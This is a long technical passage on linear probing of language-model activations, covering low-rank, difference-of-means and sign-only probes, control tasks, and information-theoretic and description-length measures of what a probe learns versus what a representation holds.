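The probe also relies on word order more than its overall score suggests. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on BERT-large and the 2023 models Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. When adverbs pushed a verb three words away from its subject, accuracy on that link fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For words ten levels deep in the tree, the probe did no better than distances between the raw activations. A linear B may also miss some syntax, since *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) reported better trees from a nonlinear version in all six languages it covered.

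### Seven dimensions or 512 neurons

Evan Hernandez and Jacob Andreas applied rank limits to ordinary classification in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*. For each rank, they trained B together with a small nonlinear network that took z as input. They recorded the lowest rank whose accuracy was within 0.05 of the best.

They used three tasks: tagging words with 45 parts of speech, naming the grammatical relation between two linked words, and finding the word that a given word depends on. Each had a control task with arbitrary labels. The part-of-speech control, for example, gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The table shows results for layer 8 of BERT.

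| Task | Dimensions needed | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe, same rank | Linear probe, no rank limit | Dimensions needed for control | Nonlinear probe on control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 7 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 256 | 0.75 |
| Type of relation | 5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 64 | 0.25 |
| Which word it depends on | 13 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 12 | 0.71 |

(The paper is inconsistent about whether the nonlinear scores are for the listed rank or the best at any rank. The linear results fit the first reading better.)

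The contrast between 7 and 256 is large but imprecise, because Hernandez and Andreas tried every rank up to 32 and then only 64, 128, 256 and so on. The control probably needs between 129 and 256 dimensions. The nonlinear network's hidden layer was as wide as its input, so a lower rank apparently also meant a smaller classifier. That would hurt most on a control task that requires memorising a tag for each word. The control for the last task needed no more dimensions than the real task. This control has only three distinct labels, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect it was too easy.

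A low rank is also weaker evidence when the classifier is nonlinear, because such a classifier could in principle read 45 tags from a single number, by dividing the number line into intervals and assigning one or more to each tag. The linear probes in the paper's appendix are therefore a better test. At rank 7, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 0.87, four points below a linear probe with no rank limit, which could have used up to 44 directions. Across all fifteen combinations of task and BERT layer, the linear probes lost at most five points at the ranks chosen for the nonlinear ones. In ELMo, an older recurrent model, the loss was eight points for one combination. The low ranks therefore mostly hold for linear probes too, although a probe that loses only five points overall could still do badly on rare tags.

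Other results suggest that BERT learned this low-rank encoding. When BERT's weights were random, probes for parts of speech needed 14 dimensions at layer 1 instead of 5, and they were less accurate. In many layers of the trained models, the subspace for parts of speech also contained smaller subspaces, about half its rank, that were enough to distinguish kinds of noun or kinds of verb. Lower layers 0, 1 and 4 of BERT had no such subspace for nouns.

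Hernandez and Andreas also tested how many neurons a probe needs. In a trained ten-dimensional probe, they set residual-stream neurons to zero one at a time, always choosing the neuron whose removal hurt the probe's performance least. Accuracy on parts of speech held steady until about 512 of the 768 neurons were left, but accuracy on types of relation began to fall immediately. They concluded that the subspaces are spread across many neurons.

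However, the two searches also differed in training, because Hernandez and Andreas trained a new probe for every rank but never retrained one after removing a neuron. The experiments by Stańczak and colleagues showed that a probe can do far worse on a subset of neurons if it isn't retrained. One reason is that removing a neuron can shift every score. For example, a neuron that averages 5 and has a weight of 0.5 adds 2.5 to a typical score. Retraining could correct for its removal by changing the probe's constant term, but without retraining, the search may have to keep the neuron even if it carries no information. Greedy removal can also miss smaller sets of neurons, and Hernandez and Andreas call their neuron counts an upper bound.

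The figure of 512 is close to what an even spread would predict. If a yes-or-no concept were spread evenly over 768 neurons with independent noise, and a dense probe were 93.3% accurate, a probe on any 512 of those neurons would have an accuracy of Φ(1.5 × √(512/768)), or 89.0%, which is within five points of the dense probe. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that part of speech is concentrated in particular neurons. This is unsurprising in the residual stream, where the axes are close to arbitrary. But the experiment doesn't rule out that a much smaller set would be enough. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed only about 35 BERT neurons for single grammatical attributes, using a probe that adapted to each set.

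### Weekdays on a circle

For some concepts, a probe limited to even the best single direction loses a lot of accuracy. One example is the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues described in 2024 as lying on a circle. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each direction. A linear probe that uses both dimensions classifies the day correctly 97% of the time. With one direction, the best possible accuracy is about 63%.

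A probe limited to one direction does badly because flattening a circle onto a line pushes days from opposite sides together. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart in the plane, but on the line the closest two days are 0.19 apart even at the best angle. With little enough noise, a probe could still distinguish seven points on a line, so the measured rank depends on the noise and the tolerance as well as the geometry.

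A rank of two doesn't prove that the days form a circle, either. Seven points scattered around a plane in no particular order could give the same accuracy. To test for a circle, a researcher has to plot z and check whether the days appear in order around it. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) argues more generally that isolated directions can fail to capture complex structures.

### Weights from a formula

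Whether a difference-of-means probe loses accuracy depends on the noise. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are Σ⁻¹δ, as before, where δ = μ₊ − μ₋. No nonlinear classifier can do better, because the hᵀΣ⁻¹h terms cancel in the log-odds. Simpler formulas for the weights are optimal under stricter conditions. The last column of the table is for a layer of 4,096 activations.

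| Weights | Optimal for Gaussian classes when | Numbers to estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| δ | Noise is independent and equally strong in every neuron | 8,192 averages |
| δ_i/σ_i² | Noise is independent but may differ in strength | 8,192 averages and 4,096 variances |
| Σ⁻¹δ | Both classes have the same covariance, whatever it is | 8,192 averages and 8,390,656 variances and covariances |

The plain difference of means is optimal whenever Σδ is a multiple of δ, because Σ⁻¹δ then points the same way as δ. Otherwise its accuracy is Φ(δ·δ / (2√(δᵀΣδ))). Let κ be the ratio of the noise variance in the noisiest direction to that in the quietest. By Kantorovich's inequality, the probe keeps at least a fraction 2√κ/(1 + κ) of the best possible separation between the classes. With κ = 4 that fraction is 80%, so if the best possible probe is 93.3% accurate, this one is at least 88.5% accurate. With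 κ = 100, the guarantee drops to 20%, which is almost useless.

*The Geometry of Truth* calls both δ and Σ⁻¹δ "mass-mean" probes and notes that the corrected version is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. It recommends the correction only when the new data comes from the same distribution as the training data. The earlier example, with neurons A = y + n and B = n, shows why. The corrected probe uses A − B and is always right on the original data. Its accuracy falls to 76% if B's noise becomes independent of A's in a new dataset, and to 69% if the noise in B changes sign. The plain difference of means ignores B and stays at 84% in all three cases.

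### Comparisons with trained probes

Logistic regression has a similar weakness when it can separate the data perfectly. As *The Geometry of Truth* explains, it then tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, and will tilt its direction to avoid interference from an unrelated feature. In experiments on Llama 2 models, published in 2023, difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as logistic regression to other collections of true and false statements.

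But a difference of means includes everything that differs between the classes on average. *The Geometry of Truth* compared statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" with their negations and found that, in some layers of Llama 2 13B, the true–false directions for the two sets were nearly perpendicular. Its suggested explanation involves a second feature, such as how closely a city and a country are associated. Among plain statements, the true ones mention closely associated pairs. Among negated statements, the false ones do. If t is the contribution of truth and c that of association, the two mean differences are

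plain statements: t + c

negated statements: t − c

These are perpendicular if t and c have the same length, so if noise is also equal in every direction, a probe trained on one set would do no better than chance on the other. Their average is t, so training on both sets removes c, which no formula could do using plain statements alone.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) also found roughly equal accuracy when they trained probes to tell correct from incorrect medical answers in four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A difference-of-means probe matched logistic regression, and a nonlinear probe added nothing meaningful. They tested transfer mainly with the logistic probe. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 on new medical specialties, by about 0.10 when they rewrote textbook questions as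 patient questions, clinical notes or slang, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam collections. Mishra and colleagues infer that part of what the probe detects is tied to the structure of the dataset.

Two probes can have similar accuracy but quite different weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of its probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity between their weights was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, even though any two versions shared three quarters of their training data. The difference of means had a median similarity of 0.99, so it is the better choice for interpreting the direction itself.

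A stable direction can still be the wrong one. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for six concepts and found that the mean differences all pointed in similar directions, because they were dominated by a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. The trained probes were nearly perpendicular to each other, with an average cosine of 0.05 in the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The paper takes this as evidence that the trained probes found what was specific to each concept. That seems plausible, but perpendicular weights are weak evidence of separate encodings, since trained weights also reflect the noise each probe cancels.

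### Keeping only the signs

The simplest way to make weights coarser is to replace each one with +1 or −1, whichever matches its sign. The cost is easy to work out if the noise is independent and equally strong in every neuron. A probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation D between the classes, so its accuracy is Φ(D cos θ / 2). For the signs of n weights,

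cos θ = Σ|w_i| / (√n √(Σw_i²))

If the weights look like draws from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, then |w_i| averages τ√(2/π), so cos θ is close to √(2/π), or about 0.80. A dense probe with 93.3% accuracy has D = 3, so the sign-only probe has an accuracy of Φ(1.5 × 0.798), or 88.4%. Storing only the signs takes a thirty-second of the space and lowers accuracy by about five percentage points.

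Slightly finer weights recover most of the loss. The table assumes the same normal weights and the best choice of allowed values.

| Values per weight | Bits per weight | Cosine with original | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (signs) | 1 | 0.798 | 88.4 |
| 3 (signs and zero) | 1.58 | 0.900 | 91.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.939 | 92.1 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.983 | 93.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.995 | 93.2 |
| Unrounded | 32 | 1 | 93.3 |

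Networks with binary weights usually multiply the signs by a scaling factor. *Training Compact Neural Networks with Binary Weights and Low Precision Activations* (2018), for example, uses the average size of the original weights. A probe for a yes-or-no concept doesn't need this factor, because it scales all the scores equally and the probe's constant term can be adjusted to match.

The formula for cos θ measures how evenly the weights are spread, so a sign-only probe does well exactly when a one-neuron probe does badly. Here are the three 900-neuron layers from the mathematical section, plus one with normally distributed weights. A dense probe is 93.3% accurate on all four.

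| Layer | Best single neuron (%) | Signs only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One strong neuron | 93.3 | 52.0 |
| Mixed | 84.1 | 80.7 |
| Normally distributed weights | about 57 | 88.4 |
| 900 equally weak neurons | 52.0 | 93.3 |

In the layer with one strong neuron, the other 899 contain only noise but still get a sign. Allowing zero weights restores the full 93.3% accuracy. In the mixed layer, setting the useless neurons' weights to zero raises accuracy from 80.7% to 87.7%. The accuracy lost by keeping only signs depends on the axes, as does the number of neurons.

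Rounding can reduce accuracy much more when neurons share noise. Suppose A = y + n as before, but B = 4n. Weights of 1 and −1/4 cancel the noise. Keeping only their signs gives A − B = y − 3n, which is 63% accurate, below the 84% that A achieves alone. Rescaling both neurons to unit variance before fitting the probe raises the sign-only version to 99%. Anyone who rounds a probe's weights should therefore standardise the activations first.

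There seem to be no published measurements of how much accuracy linear probes on language models lose when the probes' weights are rounded, so these figures remain predictions from a simple model. The closest work, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), varies the numerical precision with which the language model computes its activations, not the precision of the probe's weights. Testing the prediction would take little compute, since rounding an existing probe requires no new activations.

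### Ten activation vectors

A probe can also be small in the number of examples it is built from. Leask and Al Moubayed, in *Probing by Analogy*, write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's activation vectors:

w = c₁h₁ + … + c₁₀h₁₀

They report that this maintains performance. The score w·h is then a weighted sum of ten dot products, each between the new activation vector h and a stored one, so a researcher can try to interpret the probe by looking at the inputs that produced the stored vectors.

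Ordinary dense probes already have this form, but with many more terms. For logistic regression with a squared penalty, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

w = (1/2λ₂) Σ_i y_i σ(−y_i(w·h_i + b)) h_i

This is a weighted sum over all the training examples, with more weight on those that are harder for the probe to classify. A difference of means is also a weighted sum, with equal weights within each class. Only the small number of terms is new.

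Ten randomly chosen vectors would not be enough if noise were equally strong in all directions. With 4,096 activations and D = 3, the average of five positive examples minus the average of five negative ones would be almost perpendicular to the true difference, and the probe would be about 54% accurate. For ten to be enough, the examples must be very well chosen, or most of the variation must lie in far fewer than 4,096 directions. As with SAE latents, the storage needed depends on whether the vectors themselves are counted. Ten full vectors contain 40,960 numbers, ten times as many as a dense probe, but anyone who can run the model can recompute them from a list of the ten inputs and their coefficients, which takes very little space.

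A list of inputs can also be used in another model. Leask and Al Moubayed say their probes are invariant to affine transformations, which shift, rotate or stretch the whole activation space. One way to achieve this is to recompute the ten vectors in the new space. A shift cancels out if the coefficients add up to zero, rotations don't change the comparisons between vectors, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹, as in the corrected difference of means, compensates for stretching. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that any family of probes meant to reveal structure in a representation should be stable under such changes of coordinates. The family of all linear probes is stable, and it remains so when rank is limited, but not when the number of neurons or the precision of the weights is limited.

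Leask and Al Moubayed used their probes to study why a probe trained on a base model sometimes fails after fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). They found that in some cases the failure was partly due to simple transformations of subspaces, and that the structure of the representation had changed less than other methods indicated.

Such corrections aren't always necessary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied logistic regression probes from base models to their successors without adjustment, and the probes transferred even though the direction separating the classes had rotated. A probe can still work after considerable rotation because it loses only the part of the separation that no longer lies along w. With equal noise in every direction and D = 3, a rotation of 45° lowers AUROC from 0.983 to 0.933. A rotation of 80°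 would lower it to about 0.64, and recomputing the direction from stored inputs could then make a large difference.

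## Separating what the probe learns from what the representation holds

A linear probe can memorise words, as Antverg and Belinkov suspected their Gaussian classifier did. The activations may identify only the word "eat", and the probe may have learned from its training labels that "eat" is a verb. Held-out data doesn't reveal this, because common words appear in both the training and test sentences.

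### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control task for parts of speech gives each distinct word a random tag. If "eat" draws the tag for determiners, it counts as a determiner in every sentence. The control task uses the same 45 tags as the real task, in about the same proportions. Since nothing about a word predicts its control tag, the probe has to memorise each word's tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

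The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo. The nonlinear probes are small networks with one or two hidden layers.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
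| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The large nonlinear probes gain 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal, which is less surprising given that a few hundred common words make up about half of ordinary English text. Limiting the rank to 10 barely lowers accuracy on the real task but lowers it by seven points on the control. Hernandez and Andreas measure the same difference in dimensions, finding 7 for real tags and up to 256 for random ones.

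The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. A rank-10 linear probe and a nonlinear probe with ten hidden units both have about 10,700 weights on ELMo's 1,024 activations, but the nonlinear probe gets 17 points more on the control. (This assumes that both used ten dimensions, as the paper mostly says. One passage gives 45 for the nonlinear probes.)

Other restrictions had mixed effects. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of the two-layer probe. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the 39,832 sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary tags. But part of the increase is automatic, because with fewer training sentences, more test words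 do not appear in the training data, and no probe can predict their control tags except by chance.

Penalising large weights worked best on a harder task, finding the word that a given word depends on. The control for this task gives each word type one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. With a penalty on squared weights, it scored 90.5% and 84.3%, a selectivity of 6.2. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words using a single matrix, reached 89.0% without a penalty, with a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe could not access some information about syntax, and that a researcher might reasonably choose a less selective probe to find it.

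### Untrained networks

Control tasks replace the labels. An older kind of baseline keeps the labels and replaces the network with one whose weights are random. If a probe does as well on the random network, the credit belongs to the input and the architecture, since training contributed nothing. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo with an untrained network that received ELMo's trained, context-free word vectors. The linear probe's scores for parts of speech were as follows:

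| Activations | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The untrained network's random weights mix each word's vector with those of nearby words but destroy little of the information in it, so a probe can still identify the word. Probes on layer 2 are hardly more accurate than probes on the untrained network and less accurate than probes on layer 1, but word identity is also hardest to recover from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that probes on layer 2 rely more on something the network learned about parts of speech, and that layer 1's small lead may come from easier access to word identity.

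That reading is plausible, but the same table shows a problem with selectivity. Control accuracy is supposed to measure the probe, yet it varies by ten points across rows that all use the same probe. The control task requires word identity, which is easier to extract from some activations than from others, so selectivity always depends on the representation too.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached a similar conclusion. Its method, which queries the language model through a prompt, scored 74.5% on random tags and 94.3% on real ones. These scores made it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation contributes nothing when the labels are random.

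Selectivity also detects only one shortcut, memorising words. A probe that relies on sentence length or on a word's position will do badly on random word tags and so appear selective.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They argue that the natural aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the activations h and the label y. For any probe q,

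I(y; h) ≥ H(y) − H_q(y | h)

Here H_q(y | h) is the probe's average loss in bits, −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct label. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative, so a worse probe can only underestimate the information. In the English data, part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A simpler probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would give an estimate of 3.11 bits from the same activations. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it, and a researcher should use the most accurate probe available.

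They make two complaints about control tasks. The first is that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. This makes the task a rather odd stand-in for language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The second is that choosing probes for high selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

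Hewitt and Liang found that a nonlinear probe often mistook names such as "Environmental Systems Co." for plurals because of the final "s" in words like "Systems", and took this as a sign that the probe was combining features in its own way. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead.

They acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument. Processing can't add information about a label, so BERT's activations contain no more information about syntax than the sentence does. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, since activations are continuous numbers, so the sentence can in principle be recovered and no information is lost. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information a sentence contains about its own syntax, and the result would be the same for every network that keeps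 sentences distinct.

To get a more useful number, they compare BERT with a control function c, which discards the context and keeps only the word:

gain = I(y; h) − I(y; c(h))

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" estimates how much more information BERT's vectors carry about a linguistic property than fastText's context-free vectors, which serve as the control. In theory this gain is never negative. Each estimate used the best of 50 nonlinear probes, chosen by validation loss. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. It was 0.16 bits in English, or 4.4% of the tags' entropy, and −0.13 bits in Turkish. For the type of grammatical relation between two words, the gain was positive in every language but at most 12%.

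A negative gain means the probes failed to extract information that BERT's activations must contain. So even probes chosen only for accuracy partly measured how easy the information is to extract.

The reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that most researchers originally wanted to know how easily a concept can be extracted. If someone encrypted a layer's activations with a secret key, the mutual information would be unchanged, but neither a probe nor the network's next layer could use it. A network has limited computation left after each layer, so it matters whether a weighted sum can already extract the concept. The falling error of Alain and Bengio's probes measured this ease of extraction.

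Pimentel and colleagues largely accept this. They say simple probes may reveal whether information is structured so that later users can easily exploit it, and they end by urging the field to pursue ease of extraction. But they object that nobody had defined it properly, and that counting a probe's layers was no substitute for a definition.

One definition, published by Xu and colleagues at about the same time, names the permitted probes as part of the quantity. For a family V of probes,

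I_V(h → y) = (lowest loss in V without h) − (lowest loss in V with h)

If V, the set of functions a probe can use, contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes on at most k neurons, V-information is the information about the concept that a weighted sum of at most k neurons can extract. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can rise from one layer to the next. Plotting the accuracy of k-sparse probes against k essentially shows how it changes as V grows, in units of accuracy instead of bits.

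### The length of a message

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in a single measure. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With a good probe, she needs few bits for the labels, but Bob must have the probe as well. The description length is the total number of bits needed to send the labels and the probe.

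Their variational code pays for the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | h_i)

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights. Training produces a narrower distribution β, and the divergence between the two is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions needs little precision, so it takes few bits.

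The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any model. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, using the same random seed, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until they reach the last label. With K possible labels and S blocks ending at t₁, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θ_i}(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | h_{t_i+1}, …, h_{t_{i+1}})

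As an example with invented losses, take 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two layers, A and B:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A: bits per label | Layer A: total | Layer B: bits per label | Layer B: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.30 | 30 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.20 | 40 | 0.60 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.15 | 90 | 0.30 | 180 |
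| All | | | 260 | | 490 |

Suppose a probe trained on all 1,000 labels has a loss of 0.10 bits per label on either layer. An ordinary comparison of these losses would show no difference between the layers. Sending the labels with that final probe would take 100 bits, and Voita and Titov treat the rest of the online code, 160 bits for A and 390 for B, as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The smaller figure for A means that the concept is easier to learn from that layer.

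They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with the large two-layer probe, which had done badly on selectivity. Code lengths are in thousands of bits, and each cell gives the value for the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
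| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Treating all tags as equally likely would take about 5.1 million bits, so every code here compresses the labels considerably. On layer 1, accuracy differs by less than six points between real and random tags, while code length differs by a factor of more than five. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags because they depend only on the word, but sending them still takes 64% to 75% more bits than sending the real tags. Across ten probe architectures on this layer, accuracy ranked the two sets of tags incorrectly in eight cases, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

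The variational method also removes unneeded units during training. The probe for real tags on layer 1 started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and shrank to 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35. The probe for random tags kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260, which gives it roughly eight times as many weights. The reduction was mostly in the hidden layers, and 664 neurons is far from a local code.

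Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. For labelling the type of a phrase, such as a noun phrase, accuracy on layer 1 was 86.4% for ELMo and 77.6% when all weights above the word vectors were random, while the online codes were 570 and 1,081 thousand bits. The one exception among the seven tasks was deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. There, the variational code on layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 against 56.8 thousand bits), though the online code was still shorter for the trained one.

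The variational code length still depends on the choice of α, and the online code length on the choice of training procedure and block sizes. Both also depend on the size of the dataset, because the part due to errors grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the part due to learning the probe grows much more slowly. On a very large dataset, comparing description lengths is therefore almost the same as comparing losses.

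### Accuracy against complexity

Another response is to plot a probe's accuracy against its complexity. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes on each representation and keep those on the Pareto frontier, where no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. They can then compare representations across the whole range of complexity, or by the area under the frontier.

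They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity makes sense as the only goal. Pursuing accuracy alone leads back to the result that every network contains all the information in the sentence. If simplicity is the only goal, the best representation gives each word its own vector and ignores context, because the word is the best single clue to its part of speech. Looking up a word's label in the training data was 86% accurate for English parts of speech.

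For linear probes, they measured complexity by rank and by the nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which is easier to optimise. They also trained probes on shuffled labels and recorded the accuracy on the training set. Here each occurrence of a word gets its own random label, so there is nothing to generalise and the score reflects only how much the probe can memorise. (For linear probes, Cover's theorem gives the limit for a perfect fit.)

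When probe complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and the word-only vectors beat BERT at predicting parts of speech at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This is less surprising given that the word-only vectors, unlike BERT's activations, were trained along with the probe. Most of the learning could happen in those vectors, and neither rank nor the nuclear norm included their parameters.

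Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argued that the task was too easy, so they switched to predicting a sentence's whole dependency tree. With the shuffled-label measure, the area under the frontier in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for the word-only vectors. BERT also scored highest in three other languages, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 to fastText's 0.27.

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) searched for parts of BERT to switch off so that the rest performed the task with only a simple output layer on top, rather than adding a classifier with many weights. They compared this method with a one-hidden-layer probe on three models: the trained model, one that kept its word vectors but had a random encoder (the stack of layers above them), and a fully random one. Scores are percentages, using the standard measure for each task.

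| Task | Probe | Trained | Random encoder | All random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | One hidden layer | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency trees | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | One hidden layer | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | One hidden layer | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe scores higher than the other probe on the trained model in every task, and it has a larger gap between its scores on the trained and random models. On parts of speech, it also scores slightly higher than the other probe on random models, where a lower score would be better. But the gap is the more useful comparison, and for dependency trees it is 33 points for the subnetwork probe and 23 for the other.

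The experiments in the table used one switch for each of 768 columns in 72 weight matrices, or 55,296 bits. Cao and colleagues then varied the number of switches. With one switch per matrix, or 72 bits, the probe still did well on parts of speech and dependency trees. The accuracy of the one-hidden-layer probe had already fallen sharply at about 20,000 bits, even when each of its weights counted as only one bit.

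The 72 bits don't include the output layer, which both kinds of probe need and which has 13,073 parameters for 17 parts of speech. They also don't include BERT's own weights, which perform the computation that the switches select. Leaving those out is reasonable when BERT is the object of study, but it means the figure measures how much must be added to BERT to get the labels. A subnetwork's success is also weaker evidence than a linear probe's about what the intact network's activations contain, because the subnetwork computes something that BERT normally doesn't.

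### Counting bits for a small linear probe

The same accounting works for sparse and coarse probes. For a yes-or-no concept and 4,096 activations, the earlier table gives 131,072 bits for a dense probe and 4,096 for its signs alone, once the constant is left out. A probe on ten selected neurons needs 320 bits for the weights and must also name the neurons. There are C(4096, 10) possible sets, so naming one takes

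log₂ C(4096, 10) ≈ 98 bits

for a total of 418. (Naming the neurons one by one at 12 bits each would take 120, but that also records an order, which the probe doesn't need.)

A weight rarely needs 32 bits. By the earlier estimate, using four bits per weight lowers accuracy by only about 0.1 points, at least when noise is independent and the weights look normally distributed. At four bits per weight, the dense probe takes 16,384 bits and the ten-neuron probe takes about 138, most of which identify the neurons it uses.

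Whether using a probe reduces the total number of bits needed to send the labels depends on how many labels there are. Sending 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels directly takes 1,000 bits, so a dense probe of 131,072 bits can't reduce the total. The ten-neuron probe takes 418 bits, which leaves 582 for correcting its errors, enough if it is at least 86% accurate. With more data, if the dense probe saves a tenth of a bit per label compared with the ten-neuron probe, it makes up for its larger size after about 1.3 million labels at 32 bits per weight, or 160,000 at four.

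SAE latents complicate the count. Suppose the layer has a dictionary of 65,536 latents, and the probe uses ten of them with 32-bit weights. The cost depends on who pays for the dictionary:

| Probe | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Dense, 32-bit weights | 131,072 |
| Dense, 4-bit weights | 16,384 |
| Signs only | 4,096 |
| Ten neurons, 32-bit weights | 418 |
| Ten latents, dictionary free | 458 |
| Ten latents, paying for their ten encoder vectors | about 1.3 million |
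| Ten latents, paying for the whole encoder | about 8.6 billion |

If Bob has no dictionary, the "small" probe is ten times as large as a dense one, even when Alice sends only the parts of the dictionary it uses. But in Voita and Titov's setting, Bob already has the activations. Training an SAE requires no labels, so with enough activations he can train the same dictionary himself from an agreed recipe, and Alice doesn't have to send it. She would still have to send a rotation that turns a dense probe into a one-coordinate probe, because Bob can't work out the rotation without the labels.

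Alice still has to transmit any choice that depends on the labels, but this often takes only a few bits. Specifying the best of eight dictionaries takes 3 bits, and specifying the best of 32 layers takes 5.

### Controls for other shortcuts

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses control tasks in their original form, giving each distinct word a random part of speech as Hewitt and Liang did. Barez and colleagues also present selectivity as a standard baseline in their 2026 survey, but they describe the control as random labels for inputs and don't mention giving every occurrence of a word the same label. Without that step, a probe can only guess the control labels on new data, and selectivity becomes accuracy minus a constant. When a probe classifies whole passages, few inputs recur, so a useful control must test a shortcut other than memorizing a label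 for each input.

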